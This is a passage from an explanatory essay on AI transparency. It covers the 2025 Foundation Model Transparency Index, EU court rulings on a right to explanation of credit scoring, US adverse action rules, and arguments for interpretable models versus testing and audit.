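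Seven companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information. The average score rose by almost ten points after companies responded.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure of training data to improve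 because the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall since 2024 comes from a harder test rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The researchers added 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Before 2025, for example, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, whereas it now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also assessed several companies for the first time.

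Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that provided its computing power. The research team's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Lower participation matters for the scores too, because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. They could include information that was not yet public, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

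Even a perfect score on the index would not guarantee that anyone could verify a decision about one person. No indicator measures whether a company can explain why someone received a particular output. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text that some models write before answering, but that text may not describe what produced the answer. If a bank used IBM's model to help it refuse an applicant, the applicant could read nearly everything the index covers and still not know why the bank refused them.

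Wan and colleagues found that four companies selling mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as seven that served both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Refused applicants also bear risks, but they are usually not the developer's customers and have no contract to negotiate.

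In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should plan their disclosures around who will read them and what decisions they might inform. Wallace works at Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it; the organization publishes recommendations on disclosure. One of their examples is Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats. By the same reasoning, a system card may work well for a developer choosing a model, but an applicant needs a different document.

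### Why companies withhold information

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic told the researchers, for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and training data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer the model and find weaknesses. It also argued that details of the training data might help someone tamper with that data, an attack known as data poisoning.

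Wan and colleagues reply that companies have more choice than this suggests. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it made its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers also think companies can describe how they protect a model from theft with little or no loss of security, as Google and Anthropic do. They suspect that some companies withhold information partly to avoid lawsuits. Copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data, and publishing a model's risks could make it easier for people it harms to sue.

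IBM's example does not fully answer the competitive argument. IBM estimated that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose by revealing its methods. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it. But this argument concerns how companies build models, so it is a weaker reason to withhold test results or the code needed to repeat them.

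Companies that make decisions about people also worry that applicants will game published criteria. If the lender published its scorecard, an applicant might claim to have lived at her address for longer than she had. The lender could check addresses, and it would presumably welcome applicants paying on time to improve their payment records. Gaming is harder to deal with in fraud detection, because a thief who knows that a bank reviews every transfer above $5,000 can avoid review by sending $4,900.

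Explaining one decision usually reveals much less than publishing the model. If a lender tells an applicant that a missed payment lowered her score by 25 points, a competitor learns little about the rest of the scorecard, though one that collected hundreds of these explanations might be able to reconstruct it. Trade secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for refusing her an explanation than for keeping the model private, and courts do not always accept it.

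## The view that a right to explanation lets people contest decisions

Most of what companies publish describes their systems in general, which does little to help someone challenge a particular decision. Supporters of a right to explanation argue that if a lender rejects an applicant over a missed payment without telling her why, she can't show that the entry is an error or make the case that one missed payment should count for less. They conclude that anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes that person the reasons, whether or not software was involved.

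### The moral case

*The Right to Explanation* (2022), by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to the institutions that make decisions about them and to act on those interests. A loan applicant who knows how lenders decide can prepare before she applies, for example by paying her bills on time. If a lender refuses her and she knows why, she can correct a mistake or hold the lender to account. The argument is strongest for institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as employers, banks and the state.

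On this view, an audit cannot fully replace an explanation. An auditor might find that the lender's scorecard is right about 95% of applicants, but an applicant in the other 5% would still have no argument to make to the lender. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned against relying on individuals to police algorithms by exercising their own rights, because many people will never have the time or knowledge to argue, however good the explanation.

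In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish three reasons for wanting explanations. An explanation may respect a person's autonomy, help her act, or let people judge whether the decision had a good basis. They doubt that describing a model is enough to let people judge this, because a model can be easy to follow and still rely on a connection that makes no sense to the reader. If the lender deducted points for old cars, the applicant could confirm the age of her car and redo the sum, but she could not tell whether the age of a car ought to count. Selbst and Barocas therefore also want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices.

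A letter about one refusal also cannot show that a lender refuses recent immigrants more often than other people. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose layered explanations that cover the system as a whole, its effects on groups, and the individual decision. Much of the material would come from the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

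### Whether the GDPR contains the right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

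Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The GDPR refers to an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is in its preamble and not binding in itself. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the law entitled people to general information about how a system works, but not to the reasons for a particular decision. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

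The argument lasted eight years, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled most of it in a case about a phone contract. The court first had to decide which company owes the explanation when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

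The German court that referred the case pointed out that if that last argument succeeded, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation under Article 15(1)(h) because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The CJEU closed most of this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A lender that treats a score as one consideration among many may still fall outside the ruling, and an applicant can't easily tell how much weight her lender gave it.

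### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows what can go wrong when a person has to take an explanation on trust. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had concluded that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had so far given her little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing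 more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, so she took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

The Vienna court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, while the profile that led to the refusal of her contract rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. There were clear signs that the company had not described the actual basis for the refusal to her.

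The court appointed an expert, who listed four items that CK would need to understand the score and a fifth that she would need to test the company's account of it. The table applies all five to the lender's scorecard.

| What the expert asked for | The equivalent for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor | Her income, payment record and time at her address |
| The value the company gave her for each factor | 20, 5 and 15 points |
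| The intervals within which different people get the same value | For example, 15 points for anyone who has lived at an address for three to six years |
| The mathematical formula | Add up the points and approve anyone who reaches 50 |
| Scores that the same rule gave other people in the six months before and after | Other applicants' details and totals from the same period |

With the first four items, CK could have recalculated her score, but a company could write a formula afterwards that gave the right total. The other people's scores make that much harder, because a formula invented to fit CK's result would be unlikely to reproduce theirs as well. In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases. This is a process check that a person with a calculator could carry out. However, the expert wanted the cases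 without anonymisation, so CK would have seen other people's financial details.

The Vienna court thought that CK needed all of this. It reasoned that the right of access would be useless if people could not check what a company told them, because any company could send incorrect information. It asked the CJEU, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if it is full enough for the person to tell whether the decision was based on it.

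### How the CJEU answered

Advocate General Richard de la Tour advised the CJEU that the information must let a person verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he thought that companies need not disclose algorithms, because people without technical training could not understand them. He thought a company should instead describe its method, its criteria and the weight it gives them. The expert, however, had considered the formula indispensable for understanding the score.

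The CJEU, which is not bound by the advocate general's opinion, ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. A company must explain, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people who don't understand why a decision went against them cannot properly contest it.

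Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot avoid the duty by saying its system is too complex to explain. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

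The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. The lender could tell the applicant, "Without the missed payment you would have scored 65, and we would have approved the loan." She could then check her bank statements to see whether she had missed the payment.

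A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out a lot. Suppose a neural network rejected an application that would have succeeded either without a missed payment or with a different postcode. A letter that mentioned only the payment would be accurate, but it would hide the effect of the postcode, which might be the better ground for a complaint. However, anyone with access to the system can test a counterfactual by changing the data and running the application again.

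The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide this in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The company can therefore still keep its formula from the applicant, but only after the authority or court has reviewed it.

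### What the judgment left open

The CJEU did not directly answer whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. It considered that question together with two others about what "meaningful information" contains, and answered all three by describing the explanation a company must give. The ruling does not include the advocate general's requirement that CK be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU also did not say whether CK should get the comparison cases on the expert's list.

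Under the judgment, a person can still verify that her personal data are correct, but under the general right of access to those data, not under Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU also held that, if the Vienna court confirmed there was a separate "actual" profile of CK, she could demand to see it, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached that result and why the result differed from the one it sent her.

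That remedy depended on luck. CK could tell that something was wrong because the good score Dun & Bradstreet sent her did not fit the refusal. If the company had sent a poor score with a plausible but false explanation, she would have seen nothing odd in the documents.

The words "actually applied" give her some protection even then, because a company that describes a procedure it did not use has broken the law. But the judgment does not settle who would discover the breach. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court that receives confidential material should also check that the explanation given to the person is accurate. The CJEU answered that the authority or court must decide how much to disclose, and did not mention checking. Nothing in the ruling stops a judge who has the real formula from comparing it with the explanation, which would be easy, but a company could argue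 that the judge does not have to.

### A broader right for European borrowers

Borrowers in the EU now have a further right when a lender's assessment of whether they can repay involves automated processing of personal data. They do not have to show that the decision was fully automated. Under Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a borrower can ask for a person to intervene and can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

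Member states had to apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Article 18(8) would cover the loan applicant even if an officer had read her file and made up his own mind after seeing the score of 40, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR might not have. Article 18(8) would probably not have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract and was not borrowing money.

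The directive pairs the explanation with a review, which fits the view that people need reasons to contest a decision. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can send in her bank statements and have someone review the decision. But none of the directive, the CJEU or Article 86 of the AI Act specifies how she could establish that the explanation describes how the decision was made.

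### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used machine learning to score loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give a rejected applicant specific reasons in writing, or to tell her how to obtain them. When Congress added this duty in 1976, it said people would benefit from knowing, for example, that they were refused because they had recently changed jobs, according to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Congress also expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants could correct mistakes.

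Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision, usually as short standard phrases known as reason codes. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The simplest way to find the reasons on a scorecard is to count the points an applicant lost on each item. If an applicant lost 25 points for her payment record, 10 for income and 5 for time at her address, the letter would list the reasons in that order.

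The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, describes a slightly different calculation in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Suppose that people who only just passed scored 52 points on average, divided among the factors as follows.

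| Factor | Maximum | Her points | Points lost | Average of those who just passed | Her points against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 below |
| Income | 30 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 4 above |
| Time at her address | 20 | 15 | 5 | 16 | 1 below |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 40 | 52 | 12 below |

Payment record is the first reason under both methods. Income is the second if the lender counts points lost, but it isn't a reason if the lender compares her with people who just passed, because she scored higher on income than they did. Both methods describe the scorecard correctly, but an applicant might look for a better-paid job only if the lender listed income. So even for a model this simple, the reasons a lender gives depend partly on what it compares the applicant with.

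The letter can also be very short. The CFPB commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If an applicant lost points because of her car's age, the lender must list "age of automobile" even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The rule only partly solves the problem that Selbst and Barocas describe, because she learns which factor was used but not the justification for using it.

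The American rule is stricter about accuracy, though, than most of the newer laws on AI. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the applicant passed the scorecard and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender cannot cite a missed payment that would have justified the refusal if the refusal had another cause. But the applicant has no way to check the reasons. She receives neither her points nor the formula, and gets far less information than the Vienna expert thought CK would need.

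### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applies these rules to models that nobody can interpret. It concludes that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote adds that because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

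That footnote addressed a lender that refuses an applicant because of her postcode but, trusting its explanation tool, tells her the reason was the missed payment. Under the 2022 guidance, good faith would not have been enough, because the lender should have been able to show that the tool was right. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), warned lenders using AI not to pick a reason from the CFPB's sample forms unless it was the true one.

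The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among a group of 67 guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the agency gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on industry, and did not criticise any particular interpretation. The agency said the withdrawal would let it review the documents and that it might reissue some of them. It said it would not prioritise enforcing them in the meantime.

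The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in force, so a lender must still give specific reasons that match the factors it used. The NCLC, which advocates for consumers, argues that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. That seems right for the circulars' main conclusion, because the commentary makes no exception for complicated models. The duty to validate an explanation tool is less certain. It follows fairly naturally from a duty to be accurate, but no current CFPB guidance states it, and a lender could argue that using a widely accepted tool is enough.

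In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the date the change took effect, and the agency's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, does not list any change to the notices of reasons. An applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason, and suspects that this factor works against people of her national origin, can therefore still demand the reason but can no longer use the effects test in Regulation B to challenge it.

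## The view that serious decisions need models people can read

If nobody can read a lender's model, the lender has to get its reasons for refusing a loan from a separate explanation tool, and those reasons may be wrong. Some researchers conclude that organisations should not use such models for serious decisions. The best-known of them, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can follow from input to output.

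### Rudin's argument

A post-hoc explanation is often a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that if the imitation were perfect, a lender could discard the complicated model and use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of loan applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

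An explanation may predict a model's answers well but misdescribe how the model works. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, so an explanation based on race could predict such a model's answers fairly well and still be false. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, depends on race.

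This argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true even of a neural network. Rudin objects to them because the lender does not know whether an applicant would find it easier, for example, to pay off $5,000 of debt or to get a better-paid job.

Readable models would still be a poor choice if they made many more mistakes, but Rudin argues that they usually don't, because many different models tend to fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*. Suppose the lender's best model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of borrowers, and the lender would accept 89%. If thousands of very different models meet that standard, at least one is probably simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this argument mathematically, with the caveat that it is hard in general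 to prove that a readable model exists for a particular dataset.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the effect is strongest when outcomes are noisy, meaning the inputs only partly determine them. Loan repayment, for example, depends partly on events no application form records, such as losing a job a year later. A complicated model can fit these accidents in past data as if they were patterns, so developers have to simplify it before it predicts new cases well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists bail, parole, healthcare and lending among the areas where the effect is common. It also notes that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which might give a refused applicant grounds for appeal.

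Rudin concludes that anyone who wants to use an unreadable model for a serious decision should have to show that it is needed. When she made the argument, she had not come across a high-stakes use that needed one. But her reasoning shows only that an accurate readable model is likely to exist, so developers still have to look for one in each case.

### How scorecards and additive models work

A sparse scorecard gives whole-number points for a few items. Experts used to choose the points by judgment, but software can now find them from data. RiskSLIM, a method Rudin helped develop, considers every whole number from −10 to 10 for each item and looks for the points that minimise

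prediction error + λ × number of items used,

where λ is the extra error the developer will accept in return for removing one item. With 20 possible items there are 21²⁰ combinations, more than 10²⁶, so the method uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without trying them.

One RiskSLIM scorecard uses five items to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. People get a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24, and lose a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, for a predicted risk of 73.1%.

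The refused loan applicant can check her 40 points in the same way and see that her postcode is not on the list. But only someone with access to the lender's records can confirm that the lender used the scorecard.

A scorecard also helps a loan officer use information the model lacks. If the officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's error, he can add back the 25 points the applicant lost for it. This is much harder with an opaque model. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

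Short scorecards also reduce the risk of clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their forms, compared with 3% for a three-item scorecard.

An *additive model* is more flexible. It gives each input its own curve, reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. The loan scorecard is a simple version, with steps instead of curves. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described an additive model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die:

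score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. The baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. The age curve subtracts 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86. If a patient's other inputs add nothing, the risk is therefore about 8% for someone under 50 and 14% for someone aged 86. The model also includes the joint effects of a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a doctor can read from a coloured grid. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type.

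### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk of death

The pneumonia model came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a separate program generated readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

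The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent home patients who would have been at much higher risk without that treatment.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma did better in those records too. The researchers assumed the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew how to correct the error for asthma, but not how to find other patterns of the same kind. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care. They decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler, less accurate model.

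Caruana and colleagues later trained their additive model on data from 14,199 patients in one of the original datasets. It again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Doctors can delete or redraw a misleading curve without retraining the rest of the model.

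Whether a curve is misleading depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. The model could not show why asthma lowered the predicted risk, so someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients had to work that out.

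### How accurate readable models are

Researchers often measure accuracy by *AUC*. For a loan model, AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table compares readable and opaque models on two medical tasks from Caruana and colleagues and two datasets from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets arranged in rows and columns.

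| Task | Linear model | Additive model | Best opaque model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (AUC) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (AUC) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Borrowers in financial difficulty (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (average error, lower is better) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

On the credit data, the best opaque models would correctly rank only two more pairs of borrowers in every thousand than the additive model. Rudin reports a similar result from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, where readable models predicted default as well as opaque ones. The organisers had asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, but her team entered an additive model and won a prize.

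The linear model did noticeably worse on the credit data, so the result for additive models may not apply to the simplest readable models. A scorecard might do better than a linear model, because its points can rise and fall in steps, but *TabArena* did not test scorecards.

The wing data also fit Rudin's theory. Wing noise is a physical quantity that depends closely on the inputs, so the data contain more real patterns for a complicated model to capture.

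Newer opaque models have increased their lead. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that developers train in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. It can then make predictions for a new table by using the table's past cases as examples. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the *TabArena* rankings for October 2026, which use Elo ratings. Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, came first with 1,957, while XGBoost, an older opaque method, had 1,359 and the EBM had 1,254. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of 11. By that formula, Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

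Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a lead of 0.002 on loans counts as much as a large one on wing noise. *TabArena* also has a measure that includes size. In 2025, the best method for each dataset had an average error 14.4% lower than the EBM's. By October 2026 the gap was 20.6%, though part of the increase may be because more methods were compared. XGBoost's gap to the best method also grew, from 9.1% to 17.8%, so the EBM is now closer to the older opaque methods than it was in 2025.

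In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". The foundation models' results make that claim harder to defend for tabular data in general. But those results are averages over both noisy and predictable datasets, so they do not show whether a bank would gain much from switching.

Studies in other fields differ on whether readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were somewhat less accurate, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy. The policy study also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

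Developers may have to try several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, as a lender does when it approves or refuses loans. Methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

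### Objections and replies

Scorecards and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as income or age, and a single pixel or word seldom does. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. To identify a bird, it might match the head to that of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities for each species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that networks of this kind were as accurate as ordinary ones. People can see which parts the network matched, but they cannot follow how it calculated the similarity. Rudin accepts that very complicated networks dominate vision and language. No readable model can yet replace a large language model.

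Additive models can also become too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmissions. They reply that doctors can start with the most important terms, and that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. That is still far more than the "7±2" items Rudin says people can handle at once. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even single curves in EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for people to interpret or check against what they know. On six datasets, his models with simpler shapes had accuracy comparable to standard additive models, though slightly below models that also use pairs of inputs.

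Rudin suggests another way to handle a model's size. A lender could use a long list of rules, each enough for a refusal, and show an applicant only the rule that applied to her. She could check whether she met its conditions without reading the rest of the list. But she could not judge whether the whole list was fair, or whether another rule would have led to a refusal anyway.

People may also overlook errors in a model they can read, or misinterpret it. The age curve in the pneumonia model jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jumps came from retirement, the way doctors treat very old patients, or chance. They warn against reading the curves as causal, and think other accurate models probably contain similar jumps that nobody notices. The pneumonia case shows that experts sometimes catch such problems, and experiments can test whether ordinary users do too.

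### Whether any rule requires readable models

Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban opaque models whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. Regulators would have to decide what counts as equally accurate. A bank could argue that 0.867 is better than 0.865, while an applicant could reply that the difference is too small to justify a model she cannot check. Rudin also suggested a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable alternatives were, so they would at least have to try some. She thinks regulation is needed because companies that sell predictions have little reason to offer a simple model that customers could copy.

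The GDPR, the EU AI Act and the new rules in Colorado and California do not adopt either proposal. The AI Act requires providers to give accuracy figures, but not to compare them with those of a readable model. Rudin complained that the GDPR required only an explanation and did not make clear whether it had to be accurate. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment has since settled that the explanation must be accurate, but companies can still use models that nobody can read.

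The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 guidance on complex credit models came closest to Rudin's position. American lenders must still give accurate reasons for their decisions, which favours readable models because a lender can take the reasons directly from a scorecard. South Korea's exception for explanations that are not technically feasible could favour models that people cannot read.

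## The view that testing and audit verify better than explanation

A model that people can read may still make bad decisions. Some researchers therefore argue that a system should be judged by how often its decisions are right, and that people can measure this without knowing how the system makes them.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good grounds for both, because patients got better. Supporters of testing conclude that a hospital can also rely on an opaque diagnostic system if careful tests show it is accurate.

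Medicine also has examples of convincing explanations that harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one American trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol developed the disease and died more often than those who did not take them, and researchers stopped the trial early. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk.

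In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics often hold software to a higher standard than people. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody examines his brain to check that those reasons led to his decision. They think software should give people the kind of reasons they expect from one another, rather than a description of its inner workings. One reply is that a loan officer's prejudices affect only the applications he handles, while a flaw in a lender's model affects every applicant, which may justify a higher standard for software.

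In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve that end. If a regulator wants to know whether a lender treats immigrants worse, comparing refusal rates may be more direct than studying the model. She also thinks that tracing the causes of an output does not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her paper, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

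Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors a sound basis for trusting a prediction about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation instead. *To explain or not to explain?* describes a related argument, that clinicians care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it. But *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, though not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

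### Tests, trials and audits

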